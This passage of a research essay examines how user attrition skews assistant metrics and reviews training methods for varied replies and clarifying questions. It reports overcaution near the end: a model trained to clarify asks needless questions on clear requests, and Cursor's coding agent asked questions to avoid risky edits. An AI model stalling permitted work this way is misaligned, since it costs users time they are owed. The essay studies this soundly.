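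A developer who saw only the monthly averages might conclude that the assistant had led people to write less. Following the same 50 people throughout would correct this mistake, because their average was 16 words in the first month too. But it would exclude the 50 who left, which would hide the assistant's main fault. Dmitriev, Frasca and colleagues call this problem survivorship bias in *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* (2016), and warn that it and similar problems can affect the results of a long experiment more than the product change does. New users also shift averages, as they did in Bing Copilot.

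### What one unhelpful reply does

Xiu and colleagues at Apple measured how failures affect people's use of a voice assistant on their phones. They sampled about 14,000 users from two weeks in August 2021 and picked one interaction from each. Reviewers judged whether the reply was helpful, and the researchers checked when the person next used the assistant. The share of helpful replies is about 80 per cent in the paper's text, but 92 per cent by the counts in its supplement.

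People who get unhelpful replies may differ from others in many ways, so the researchers weighted the two groups to make them comparable. They estimated each person's probability *e* of getting an unhelpful reply, based on the request, the device, the time of day, how often the person had used the assistant before and several other factors. They then gave people who got an unhelpful reply a weight of 1 − *e* and people who got a helpful one a weight of *e*.

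Suppose 100 people ask rare questions and 20 of them get unhelpful replies, so *e* is 0.2. Those 20 have a total weight of 20 × 0.8 = 16, and the other 80 have a total of 80 × 0.2 = 16. Rare questions therefore have the same total weight in both groups, and so does every other kind of request.

After this adjustment, people who had received an unhelpful reply were less likely to have come back. The gap was largest at about 24 hours, at 3.2 percentage points, and was statistically significant from 8 to 65 hours. After about a week, it could easily have been due to chance. These people were also active on fewer of the next three days, but the effect over 14 days was weaker and not always significant. A single unhelpful reply seems to delay people's next use more than it makes them leave permanently.

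The weighting can only adjust for what the researchers measured. For example, a traveller may ask an unusual question because she is on holiday, get a poor reply, and not need the assistant the next day because she is flying home. The holiday would then explain both the poor reply and her absence.

An experiment that assigns errors at random avoids this problem. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool and win 50 cents if it succeeded. They bid 27 cents on average after seeing one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. If the tool kept failing at the rate they had seen, that chance would be worth 45 cents after one error and 25 after five, so bids fell by 6 cents when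 the value fell by 20.

The average bid was similar whether the errors had been on simple diagrams (23 cents) or complex ones (25 cents). This experiment supports the claim that failures reduce use, but the average bids do not show whether people avoid only the kind of task that failed, which would make their requests less varied.

### Did newcomers adapt or leave?

To study how requests change over months, Xiu and colleagues took a second sample of 5,000 people who used a new version of the software released in late 2021. They counted people as new if they had not used the assistant in the first 60 days of the six-month period. About 17 per cent of the sample met this definition, though some of them were probably returning users.

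The researchers measured how unusual each request was by its *perplexity*. A language model, trained on requests about the same subject, assigns a probability *P* to the whole request. If the request has *N* words, then

perplexity = (1 / *P*)^(1/*N*)

For example, if the model assigns a probability of one quarter to each word of a five-word request, *P* is 1/1,024 and the perplexity is 4. This is the same perplexity as if each word were picked at random from four words. "What is the weather" scored 3.3, while "When is the full moon" scored 15.7.

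In the first month, newcomers' requests had 30 per cent higher perplexity than those of established users. The difference then gradually disappeared, but some of this convergence could come from people leaving. Newcomers active for no more than 30 days had an average perplexity of 10.6, while those active for more than three of the four months of follow-up averaged 7.5. If each group made half of the requests at first, the overall average would fall from 9.05 to 7.5 once the short-term users had left, even if nobody changed how they spoke.

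Xiu and colleagues think it plausible both that some people adapted to the assistant and that others gave up, but they do not estimate how much each contributed. Plotting monthly perplexity for only the people who stayed would show how much they adapted, which a single average for the whole period cannot do.

Perplexity also depends on both wording and subject. "Show me hourly weather forecast" scored 17.1 because of its unusual phrasing, although the subject is common, while the question about the full moon scored nearly as high because few people ask it. Falling perplexity may therefore mean that people ask for fewer kinds of things, or that they ask for the same things more plainly.

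In this study, failed requests appear to drive the narrowing, rather than successful ones. In the first sample, the assistant gave unhelpful replies to 20 per cent of high-perplexity requests and 7 per cent of low-perplexity ones. The people who left were those who made high-perplexity requests. Nothing in the study suggests that people narrowed their requests because the assistant did what they asked. The study did not compare assistants trained on different rewards, so it cannot show whether a reward made these failures more common.

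The departure of some users also complicates comparisons of current assistants. For example, longer-term Claude users have a success rate about 4 percentage points higher than newer users, even after Anthropic adjusts for the task, the model and other factors.

Departures alone could produce a gap this large, even if no user learned anything. Suppose half of newcomers succeed in 45 per cent of their conversations and the other half in 85 per cent, for an average of 65 per cent. If the more successful half are one and a half times as likely to stay, they make up 60 per cent of those who remain, and the average rises to 69 per cent.

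### Learning to speak to a machine

Earlier studies of spoken systems show more clearly that individuals adapt. *Learning to Speak to a Spoken Language System* (Levow, 2003) followed 14 new users of a telephone service that read out emails, calendars, weather reports and share prices. The trial also included four of the system's developers and recorded about 60 hours of calls over several months.

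At first, the new users spoke about 54 different words per hundred. This soon fell to 35, while the developers used 50. The new users also made fewer requests that the system could not recognise, mostly by avoiding words and constructions outside its vocabulary and grammar. When Levow left out the errors caused by such requests, the remaining error rate did not fall significantly. Recognition therefore seemed to improve mainly because users made fewer of these requests.

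Levow's analysis over time follows the same people, so users leaving cannot explain the change. But it covers only people who spoke to the system more than 200 times, and those who gave up early may have behaved differently. Any two of the people who stayed shared only about half their vocabulary, so they did not all settle on the same words. WildChat users' habits similarly became more fixed without becoming more alike.

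People can also pick up a system's words without having been misunderstood first. *Lexical entrainment of real users in the let's go spoken dialog system* (Parent and Eskenazi, 2010) reports that real callers to a bus information service changed their words when the service changed its own. A traveller may start writing "itinerary" instead of "plan" because the assistant does. This imitation would make her wording more predictable even if the assistant answered every request perfectly.

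### Surveys that miss dissatisfied users

Asking users directly does not solve the problem, because dissatisfied people are less likely to be around to answer. Xiu and colleagues calculate how far this could distort a survey of active users. Let *s* be the true share of satisfied users and Δ*p* the amount by which dissatisfaction lowers the probability of returning. If the number of active users stays roughly constant, then

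surveyed satisfaction = *s* / (1 − (1 − *s*) × Δ*p*)

In one example, 60 per cent of users are satisfied, and dissatisfied users are 30 percentage points less likely to return. Among returning users in the survey, the satisfied share is then 0.60 / (1 − 0.40 × 0.30), or 68 per cent.

Suppose 600 of last month's 1,000 users were satisfied and 400 were dissatisfied. If 80 per cent of the satisfied users and 50 per cent of the dissatisfied users return, that leaves 480 satisfied and 200 dissatisfied people. Another 200 people, 120 of them satisfied, return after a longer absence. The survey therefore covers 880 people, of whom 600, or 68 per cent, are satisfied.

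The 30-point difference is assumed, however, and is more than nine times the largest effect measured. With a difference of 3.2 points, the survey would report 60.8 per cent, and few developers would worry about an error that small.

Small differences in retention can still add up if people leave for good. Suppose 60 per cent of users are satisfied at the start. Each month, satisfied users have a 90 per cent chance of staying and dissatisfied users an 86.8 per cent chance. If nobody joins or switches between the two groups, about 70 per cent of the remaining users are satisfied after a year. It is unclear whether this happens with a real assistant, since the measured effect of one unhelpful reply faded within days.

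### A rising completion rate without a better assistant

The same process can make an assistant appear to complete a larger share of tasks. Suppose people make 500 easy requests, such as opening hours, and 500 hard ones, such as a step-free route through Alfama. The assistant completes 90 per cent of the easy requests and 50 per cent of the hard ones. In each later round, people repeat only the requests that the assistant completed.

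| | Easy requests | Hard requests | Share easy | Completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 500 | 500 | 50% | 70% |
| After one round | 450 | 250 | 64% | 76% |
| After two rounds | 405 | 125 | 76% | 81% |
| After three rounds | 365 | 63 | 85% | 84% |

The completion rate has risen from 70 to 84 per cent, although the assistant's quality has not changed. But the number of completed tasks has fallen from 700 to about 360, so a developer who tracked both figures would notice that something was wrong.

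The table would look the same whether people left or adapted. Each person might make only one kind of request and leave when it fails, or everyone might make both kinds and stay, but stop asking for step-free routes. Distinguishing these cases requires records that link requests to individuals.

A steady supply of newcomers does not solve the problem. If 50 easy and 50 hard requests arrive each round, traffic eventually settles at 500 easy and 100 hard requests per round, because hard requests disappear five times as fast. The completion rate is then 83 per cent, even though only 70 per cent of new requests succeed. The total number of requests has also stopped falling, so it can no longer be used to detect the problem.

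The size of the effect depends on how often people give up on a request after it fails. If they drop only half of the requests that fail, easy requests make up 67 per cent of traffic after three rounds and the completion rate is 77 per cent. If a failure lowers the chance of repeating a request by 3.2 percentage points, easy requests make up only 51 per cent of traffic after three rounds. The Apple study measured whether people used the assistant again at all, not whether they repeated the same kind of request, so we can't tell from it which rate is realistic.

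### Test sets and training data drawn from logs

Developers who test new models on recent requests may choose the wrong one if people have stopped making hard requests. Suppose the old model completes 90 per cent of easy requests and 50 per cent of hard ones, while a new model completes 94 per cent and 40 per cent. On the original mix of requests, the new model completes 67 per cent overall, compared with 70 per cent for the old one. On the requests that remain after three rounds, it completes 86 per cent, compared with 84. The developer would release the worse model, and people who still ask for step-free routes would have even more reason to stop.

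Training data can be even less balanced than traffic. Hard requests make up about 15 per cent of traffic after three rounds. If the developer keeps only conversations in which the assistant succeeded, their share falls to 9 per cent, because half of the hard requests fail. The next model would then learn mostly from easy requests, although half of what people originally wanted was hard. In this case, the training data narrowed because the assistant failed at hard requests, not because people became satisfied with finished answers.

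Data from Claude suggest that results from logs can differ greatly from results on fixed tasks. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person about two hours. Anthropic estimated that in real conversations on Claude's chat website, the model succeeded half the time on tasks that would take a person about 19 hours.

The gap between 2 and 19 hours exists partly because people choose tasks they expect the model to complete. They also break long tasks into steps and correct the model along the way, and the two estimates use different methods. For software that connects to Claude directly, the figure was about 3.5 hours.

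Xiu and colleagues recommend sampling from everyone who has used an assistant, not just those active in a given period, and making sure the sample includes newcomers and unusual requests. In the example above, a developer could count each hard request 3.4 times and each easy one 0.59 times, which brings the completion rate back to 70 per cent.

To choose these weights, the developer needs to know the original mix. Requests from people's first few sessions provide an estimate, but even these depend on what people already expect an assistant to do. If someone never asks for a step-free route because a friend said it wouldn't work, the log has no such request from them to reweight.

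### An experiment that could separate the explanations

To test whether rewarding an assistant for completing tasks changes its users, a developer must randomly assign each person, rather than each conversation, to an assistant. Otherwise a traveller might get a finished itinerary from one assistant on Monday and a question from the other on Tuesday, and her habits would reflect both. The developer should identify people by their accounts rather than by browser cookies, because someone who deleted their cookies would count as one person leaving and another arriving, and might be assigned to the other assistant.

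The assistants should differ only in the reward used to train them. Both would start from the same reference model and be trained for equally long on the same prompts. One reward might score whether the first reply completes the task, and the other whether the task is complete by the end of the conversation. The developer would keep the speed, interface and memory features the same, leave both models unchanged during the experiment, and not train on logs from the experiment.

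Kirk and colleagues have already run a similar experiment on a different question, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). They randomly assigned 3,534 participants to models that sought a personal relationship with them to different degrees, and exposure lasted up to four weeks. They adjusted the models' internal activity instead of training them on different rewards, so the trials test the effects of this behaviour but not whether a reward produces it.

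Participants found moderately relationship-seeking models more appealing than weakly or strongly relationship-seeking ones. A test with only a weak and a strong version could have missed this, which is a reason to try more than two weights on task completion. Over the four weeks, people's desire to keep using the relationship-seeking models also diverged from how much they enjoyed them. Experiments on rewards should therefore measure what people think of the assistant as well as how often they visit.

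### Counting the people who leave

The analysis has to include everyone assigned to each assistant. Simionato, Tonon and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing*, do this by multiplying the average activity of people who are still there by the share who are still there, and adding up the results over time:

total activity per person = Σ *m*(*t*) × *S*(*t*)

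Here *m*(*t*) is the average among active users at time *t*, and *S*(*t*) is the share of people who are still active.

A test of this used two weeks of click data from 41,768 users and added simulated effects of showing more advertisements. Total clicks fell because the simulation made more people leave. The change still looked harmless in the long run when measured by clicks per active user, which rose at first and then returned almost to normal.

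Suppose 60 per cent of the people assigned to one group still use an assistant in the sixth month, compared with 50 per cent in the other. Active users in both groups make an average of six kinds of request that month, but the average across everyone originally assigned, counting those who left as zero, is 3.6 in the first group and 3.0 in the second.

Counting people who left as zero makes sense when measuring how much people use this assistant, but not when measuring how varied their interests are or how well they can plan a trip. To measure those things, the researchers would have to contact the people who left and give them the same tasks as everyone else. They should also ask why they left, because some will have found the assistant useless, while others will have learned to manage without it or finished their holiday.

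### Giving everyone the same assistant afterwards

People may write less during the experiment because their assistant asks them fewer questions. To find out whether they have formed a habit of writing less, the developer can give both groups the same assistant afterwards. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) used this design to study how Google search users became more or less likely to click on ads.

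Suppose two groups of users both write 18 words per request before the experiment. During the experiment, people whose assistant was rewarded for completing the task in its first reply write 12, while the others still write 18. Both groups then switch to the same assistant. If the first group then writes 15 words and the second 18, half of the difference has persisted as a habit. If both write 18, the first group was only responding to its assistant. The researchers should measure this from the first day after the switch, because habits may fade.

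The shared assistant should be new to both groups. If the second group had already been using it, only the first group would switch models, and switching can itself disrupt people's habits. The comparison also covers only people who stayed, so the researchers should compare how the remaining members of each group wrote before the experiment. If those in the first group already wrote shorter requests than those in the second, some of the difference afterwards comes from who left.

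Hohnhold and colleagues suggest a way to get results without waiting until the end. Each day, the developer would take a new random sample of people who normally use the second group's assistant and give them the first group's for that day only. The sample and the first group would then be using the same assistant, so any difference between them should come from the first group's longer experience with it.

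At Google, these studies usually lasted about three months, and people's behaviour changed quickly at first, then more slowly as it approached its new level. If a habit followed this curve and reached 63 per cent of its final strength after 30 days, it would reach 95 per cent after 90, so a one-month experiment would miss more than a third of the effect.

Companies can keep groups of users separate for much longer than this. In *The consumer welfare effects of online ads*, Collis describes how platforms such as Facebook withhold all new changes from a group of users to measure the combined effect of those changes over time. For an assistant, this method would measure that combined effect but not how much the reward contributed to it.

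### How many people it would take

A common approximation for the number of people needed in each group is

*n* = 16 × (standard deviation / difference)²

To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a study needs about 16 × (standard deviation / difference)² people per group. If the standard deviation is 30 per cent of the mean, detecting a difference of 2 per cent of the mean requires 16 × (30 / 2)², or 3,600 people per group. Detecting a 1 per cent difference would require 14,400 per group.

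Some outcomes require many more people. The number of conversations varies greatly between people, and if its standard deviation were as large as its mean, detecting a 2 per cent difference would take 40,000 people per group. Detecting a change from 50 to 51 per cent in the share of people who return would take the same number. Detecting a difference of 3.2 percentage points, as in the Apple study, would take about 3,900 per group.

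These numbers count only people whose outcomes the researchers can measure. If 40 per cent leave and cannot be reached, each group must start with 6,000 people to end with 3,600. Recruiting more people makes the estimate more precise, but it will still be biased if mainly people who make difficult requests stop using one assistant, while people stop using the other at random.

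## Training changes that keep variety and user participation

An experiment that compares rewards might show that one of them makes replies more alike or stops the assistant from asking questions. These faults need different remedies because an assistant can have one without the other. It might suggest a different Lisbon itinerary to every traveller without asking who is travelling, or ask each time and still send everyone to Alfama, Belém and Sintra.

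### Favouring rare good replies

Collecting more preference data is unlikely to make replies more varied. Skobelev and colleagues note that the ways in which preference training narrows a model's output persist as the data grow. In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead change which replies the training compares. Developers who use DPO often have the model write several replies to a prompt, then train it to prefer the one with the highest reward to the one with the lowest. The new method, DivPO, chooses the pair differently:

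1. The model writes a pool of replies, and a reward model scores them.
2. Replies near the top of the range of scores form a good group, and those near the bottom form a poor group. A setting called *ρ* determines how much of the range each group covers.
3. The model learns to prefer the rarest good reply to the most common poor one.

Suppose ten Lisbon itineraries score from 4 to 9. With *ρ* at 30 per cent, those scoring at least 7.5 count as good and those scoring 5.5 or less count as poor. DPO would train the model to favour the best tour of famous sights, which scored 9, over the lowest-scoring reply. DivPO might train it to favour the only tour of tile workshops, which scored 7.8, over a badly planned tour of famous sights that resembles several others in the pool. Developers can judge a reply's rarity by the probability the model gives it, by how often its words appear in the pool,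 or by asking another language model.

Lanchantin and colleagues first had Llama 3.1 invent random people, each with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. Before further training, the model used the name Astrid more than 10 per cent of the time. The table shows results from 10,000 attempts per model. Diversity is the number of different answers divided by the number of correctly formatted attempts, averaged over names, cities and occupations.

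| Model | Diversity | Right format | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 24.1% | 45.5% | 0.141 |
| After DPO | 8.5% | 99.99% | 0.139 |
| After DivPO | 54.1% | 99.8% | 0.141 |

Diversity was more than six times as high after DivPO as after DPO. The original model's figure is somewhat inflated because fewer than half of its attempts counted, and a smaller sample contains fewer repeats.

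Inventing people is an easy test because no first name is wrong. In a harder test, the models suggested five keywords for a story with a given title. With *ρ* at 30 per cent, the keywords were 74.6 per cent more varied than after DPO, and the reward model's score was 6.4 per cent lower. But when Llama turned the keywords into one-paragraph stories, these contained only 15 per cent more distinct words than those based on DPO's keywords. Raising *ρ* to 50 per cent increased this gain to 30 per cent but lowered the score by 7 per cent. Only a reward model judged the stories, so it is unclear whether readers would notice either change.

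DivPO could also train a model to make rare mistakes. If the reward model doesn't account for opening hours, an itinerary that includes a closed museum can score as well as a correct one, and DivPO may select it as the reply to imitate if the mistake is unusual. The experiments did not include factual questions. Developers could reduce the risk by measuring rarity only in the parts of a reply that are a matter of choice, such as which neighbourhoods to visit.

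### Keeping preferences in proportion

DivPO keeps the usual training objective, whereas Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, change its penalty. The usual penalty both keeps the policy close to the reference model and keeps its probability spread over many replies. A single number, *β*, controls both effects. *Soft Preference Learning* separates them by maximising

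average reward + *α* × entropy − *β* × cross-entropy

Entropy is higher the more evenly the policy spreads its probability over replies. Cross-entropy is higher the less likely the reference model is to give the policy's replies. If *α* equals *β*, this is the standard objective. The best policy is now

π(*y*) ∝ π_ref(*y*)^(*β*/*α*) · exp(*r*(*y*) / *α*)

The new number *α* therefore determines how strongly training amplifies annotators' preferences. In the Lisbon example, where the reference model gives itinerary A 60 per cent of the time and 60 per cent of annotators prefer it, keeping *β* at 0.1 gives these results:

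| *α* | Odds of A against B | Share of A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (standard training) | 86.5 | 98.9% |
| 0.2 | 9.3 | 90.3% |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 70.9% |
| 1 | 1.6 | 61.0% |

Raising *α* also helps when the reference model heavily favours one response. In one case, the model gave response A 99 per cent of the time, although 60 per cent of annotators preferred B. Standard training with *β* = 1 barely reduced A's share, but training with *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.1 reduced it to 51 per cent.

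In practice, Slocum and colleagues got the best results with *α* between *β* and 1, because quality drops when *α* is too high. They suggest that some disagreement between annotators is noise. In the preference data they used for general chat, annotators disagreed about 37 per cent of the time. A policy that preserves this disagreement also preserves any mistakes behind it, such as an annotator misreading a reply.

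Sampling from a DPO-trained model at a higher temperature adds variety by making the choice of each token more random, but one odd token can soon turn the rest of the reply into nonsense. Slocum and colleagues compared this approach with Soft Preference Learning on Mistral 7B, pairing each of three quality measures with each of three diversity measures. Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off between quality and diversity than a higher temperature on all nine pairs, and beat every sampling method they tried on six of them.

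In mathematics, models trained for more variety were less accurate on a single attempt, and standard DPO did best on easy and medium problems. On the hardest problems in GSM8K, Soft Preference Learning did 10 per cent better than DPO when each model had 128 attempts and one correct answer was enough. It needed only 84 attempts to match DPO's result with 128. This helps someone who can check many solutions automatically, but a chat user usually sees only one.

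### Asking for several answers

Users can get more variety from an assistant without retraining it. Zhang and colleagues attribute uniform replies partly to annotators' preference for familiar wording. They propose *verbalized sampling*, in which the prompt asks for several answers and the probability of each. For example, a user asks for five jokes about coffee and their probabilities instead of a single joke. In creative writing, Zhang and colleagues report 1.6 to 2.1 times the diversity of a direct request, with no loss of factual accuracy or safety.

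Asking the model for probabilities, as verbalized sampling does, may be unnecessary. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with a plain request for all the answers, using simple questions that have many answers. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers, its coverage was 92.8 per cent with the plain request and 87.2 per cent with verbalized sampling. For a small Llama model, the figures were 92.4 and 93.8 per cent.

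*Gacha Decoding* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also found that asking for a list often worked better than more elaborate methods, including on Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. A list helps because the model can see its earlier answers and avoid repeating them. The researchers tuned the length of the list and collected up to 512 replies per prompt, far more than usual, and they suspect this is why lists did better than in previous studies.

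Their own method uses a random number generator to make the decisions that shape a reply. The model first names these decisions without making any of them. For a Lisbon trip, they might be the theme, the neighbourhoods and the pace. The model then lists options for the theme, and the generator picks one, such as tiles. Next, the model lists neighbourhoods that suit a trip about tiles, the generator picks again, and so on. Finally, the model proposes several complete plans, the generator picks one, and the model writes the reply. Because the variety comes from the generator, the method works even if the model always picks its most likely token. It also improves as models get better at following instructions.

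In tests on open-ended chat requests with Claude Opus 4.8, 256 replies per prompt from the planning method were 7.1 times as diverse as those from direct requests. The method needed about 55 replies to match the diversity of 256 replies from lists. The comparison excluded replies that scored below 95 per cent of the direct replies' average quality, so bad replies couldn't inflate the result. However, a language model judged quality, and the planning takes several extra steps for each reply.

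Lists and random selection also differ in who sees the variety. A traveller who asks for five itineraries can compare them and choose. If the assistant picks one at random, a thousand travellers get different itineraries, but each sees only one and may get tile workshops when she would have preferred a castle.

Developers can combine such prompts with changes to the model itself. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) restores some of a trained model's layers to their pretrained state. This increased the diversity of answers to open-ended questions in three model families while keeping precision high. It still helped when the prompt used verbalized sampling.

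### Rewarding a reply for how the conversation goes on

None of these methods gives an assistant a reason to ask the traveller anything. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, provide one by simulating what happens after a reply. For each reply that the assistant might give, a second language model plays the user, and the two continue for up to two more turns. The training repeats this three times and gives the reply the average reward of the resulting conversations:

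reward = task success − min(*λ* × tokens, 1) + interactivity

Task success is measured by comparing the final result with a reference solution, for example by running code against tests. The middle term is a penalty for the amount of text the user reads and writes, up to a maximum of 1. In coding and mathematics, *λ* is 0.0005, so 1,000 tokens give a penalty of 0.5. Another language model scores interactivity from 0 to 1.

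In an invented example, a user asks for a script but leaves out an important detail. If the assistant guesses, the conversation succeeds 40 per cent of the time, takes 1,600 tokens because of corrections, and scores 0.3 for interactivity, for a total of 0.4 − 0.8 + 0.3 = −0.1. If it asks first, the conversation succeeds 60 per cent of the time, takes 1,200 tokens and scores 0.6 for interactivity, for a total of 0.6 − 0.6 + 0.6 = 0.6. Wu and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a judge of single replies preferred code based on wrong assumptions to a reply that asked about them, but scores from simulated conversations strongly favoured asking.

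GPT-4o-mini played the users in this training. It was instructed to be vague at first to save effort, make occasional mistakes, state preferences, answer the assistant's questions and avoid digressions. Each simulated user had a fixed goal, such as reproducing a particular article. The training therefore rewards questions that uncover an existing goal, but not questions that help someone form a new one, such as a traveller who realizes during the conversation that she would rather go somewhere else.

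Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 in this way and compared it with the original model when a prompt told it to ask clarifying questions:

| Task | Success, prompted | Success, trained | Tokens, prompted | Tokens, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents (similarity to the target, out of 100) | 35.0 | 36.8 | 2,180 | 2,000 |
| Code that passes tests | 11.0% | 13.0% | 1,510 | 1,310 |
| Correct mathematics answers | 12.5% | 16.5% | 2,900 | 2,370 |

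The paper reports an average gain in success of 18.5 per cent, which amounts to only 2 to 4 points. Interactivity rose by 46 per cent, but this is less impressive than it sounds because the training directly rewarded it. A comparison with training that rewarded only the immediate reply is more informative. It used the same kinds of reward without simulating later turns, and the model did worse on success, length and interactivity in the document task. Accounting for later turns therefore seems to matter in itself.

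### The trial with real people

Wu and colleagues also paid 201 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small online jobs, to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with an assistant. Each person used the original Llama, the version prompted to ask questions, or the trained model, without knowing which.

Of the participants who used the trained model, 57 per cent rated their document 9 or higher out of 10, compared with 39 per cent of those who used the original. The paper's headline claim that satisfaction rose by 17.6 per cent seems to come from this gap. With about 65 people per assistant, the gap has a margin of error of about 17 points, so the true gap could be close to zero. The evidence on engagement is a little stronger, with 64 per cent of participants finding the trained model highly engaging, compared with 43 per cent for the original.

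People also finished 10.4 per cent faster with the trained model than with the original, and 15.6 per cent faster than with the prompted one. One participant liked its questions for "making you think of things you never thought of", while another complained about having to repeat information. Ratings of the original model fell in later turns, but ratings of the other two rose.

These results suggest that well-chosen questions can save people time, but not that people would keep using an assistant that asks them. Participants had to complete at least eight turns, so they could not quit after the first question, and the study did not check whether they would come back. They also started with only a rough idea of what to write, so questions were more useful to them than they would be to someone looking up a train time.

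### Needless questions

Training a model to ask clarifying questions can make it ask unnecessary ones. Wu and colleagues tested their coding model on clear and ambiguous questions about short texts. It asked for clarification on 53 per cent of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16 per cent for the original Llama. But it answered only 72 per cent of the clear questions directly, compared with 90 per cent for Llama, so it asked nearly three times as many unnecessary questions.

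Whether this is an improvement depends on how often real requests are ambiguous. If asking a needless question is as bad as failing to ask a necessary one, the trained model makes the right choice more often than the original only when at least a third of requests are ambiguous. If one in ten were ambiguous, the trained model would choose correctly 70 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent for the original.

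A flat bonus for every question would make the problem worse. If each turn subtracts 1 point and each question adds 2, even a useless question raises the score by 1. Sun and colleagues avoided this by penalising questions that took effort to answer and rewarding agents for success and for respecting users' preferences.

Simulated users make it hard to set such a penalty correctly because they answer the fifth question as readily as the first. GPT-4o-mini simulated the user in both CollabLLM's training and its automatic tests, so the test scores could partly reflect adaptation to that model. Developers could use logs to make simulated users ignore questions or leave as often as real users do, but the simulation would still reflect only how people reacted to the old assistant.

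### Varying the moves in a conversation

An assistant can ask questions and still respond in the same way every time. In *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue*, Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) sorted emotional support replies into ten tactics, including advice, validation, paraphrasing and questions, and measured how often a tactic in one reply reappeared in the next. Tactics reappeared 50 to 56 per cent of the time with language models and 27 per cent with human supporters.

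Part of this gap probably arises because models write longer replies. In a later test, human replies averaged 21 words and two tactics, while an untrained model's averaged 70 words and 4.5 tactics. If tactics were chosen at random from a set of ten, a tactic used in one reply would recur in the next 45 per cent of the time with 4.5 tactics per reply, and 20 per cent of the time with two. But length does not explain the whole gap, because models were much more likely to use a tactic if they had just used it, whereas for people this made little difference.

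The researchers also had user ratings for 69 conversations. Users tended to be less willing to use the assistant again after conversations with more repetition (correlation −0.287, *p* = 0.017). This is weak evidence that repetition drives people away, because it was the only significant result among eight correlations. If none of the eight relationships were real and the tests were independent, there would be about a 13 per cent chance of at least one result this strong. The ratings also measure whether people said they would use the assistant again, not whether they did.

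To reduce repetition, Zhan and colleagues trained two small Qwen models with a reward for empathy and a reward for novelty. A classifier labels the tactic in each sentence, and novelty measures how far the mix of tactics has moved from the previous reply:

novelty = Σ *q* ln(*q* / *p*)

Here *q* is a tactic's share of the new reply, *p* is its share of the previous reply, and the sum runs over all ten tactics. A small amount added to every count prevents division by zero, and the score cannot exceed 5. Suppose the previous reply had two sentences of advice and two of information. A new reply with the same mix scores 0. A reply with one sentence each of advice, information, validation and questioning scores 0.8, and a reply with two questions and two sentences of validation scores 2.4.

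The table shows the results for 315 replies. Repetition is the chance that a tactic reappears in the next reply. A language model scored empathy from 1 to 5.

| Training or prompt | Empathy, 1.7B model | Repetition, 1.7B model | Empathy, 4B model | Repetition, 4B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | 3.60 | 0.51 | 3.75 | 0.57 |
| Prompt listing tactics already used | 3.89 | 0.40 | 3.78 | 0.40 |
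| Reward for empathy only | 4.42 | 0.65 | 4.62 | 0.67 |
| Reward for empathy and novelty | 4.54 | 0.51 | 4.67 | 0.42 |

The reward for empathy produced most of the gain in empathy, but it also made the models more repetitive. Adding novelty to the reward reversed the increase in repetition, though only the larger model became less repetitive than it was with a simple prompt. Telling the models which tactics they had already used reduced repetition at least as much without any training, but had little effect on empathy. Verbalized sampling reduced repetition with the simple prompt but not with prompts that already described the tactics, and it made replies less empathic in every case.

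The results depended heavily on what the bonus rewarded. When the researchers rewarded a range of tactics within each reply instead of novelty, the models used nearly nine of the ten tactics in every reply. This made successive replies more alike, and repetition rose to 0.86. The models also began to talk about themselves.

In these tests, the models wrote each reply as a continuation of an existing conversation between two people, so they never had to deal with the consequences of their own earlier replies. Zhan and colleagues explain that testing live conversations would require people to share distressing experiences with an experimental system and would need safeguards such as access to human support.

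Assistants that carry out tasks can also add variety by chatting with users. Papaioannou, Dondrup and colleagues (2017), in *Hybrid chat and task dialogue for more engaging hri using reinforcement learning*, built a robot that learned to combine tasks and chat. People rated it as more pleasant than a task-only version, and it met their expectations better. Task completion did not fall significantly, although this does not rule out a small loss. People talking to a robot may welcome chat more than people who open an assistant to fix a spreadsheet.

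### What has reached live users

None of the studies of DivPO, Soft Preference Learning, CollabLLM or the empathy training reports a test in a deployed assistant. The prompting methods are easier to adopt, but their results also come from test sets, which don't measure the effort a user would spend reading five itineraries to choose one.

The closest evidence from live products comes from Google Assistant and Cursor. Google's reward for later turns led to more questions, but its training did not simulate users for each candidate reply, and the conversations were about animals, a topic where longer conversations are usually better. Cursor had the opposite problem, because its coding agent asked questions to avoid risky edits. Cursor corrected this, but its account doesn't show whether the agent stopped asking useful questions as well as needless ones.
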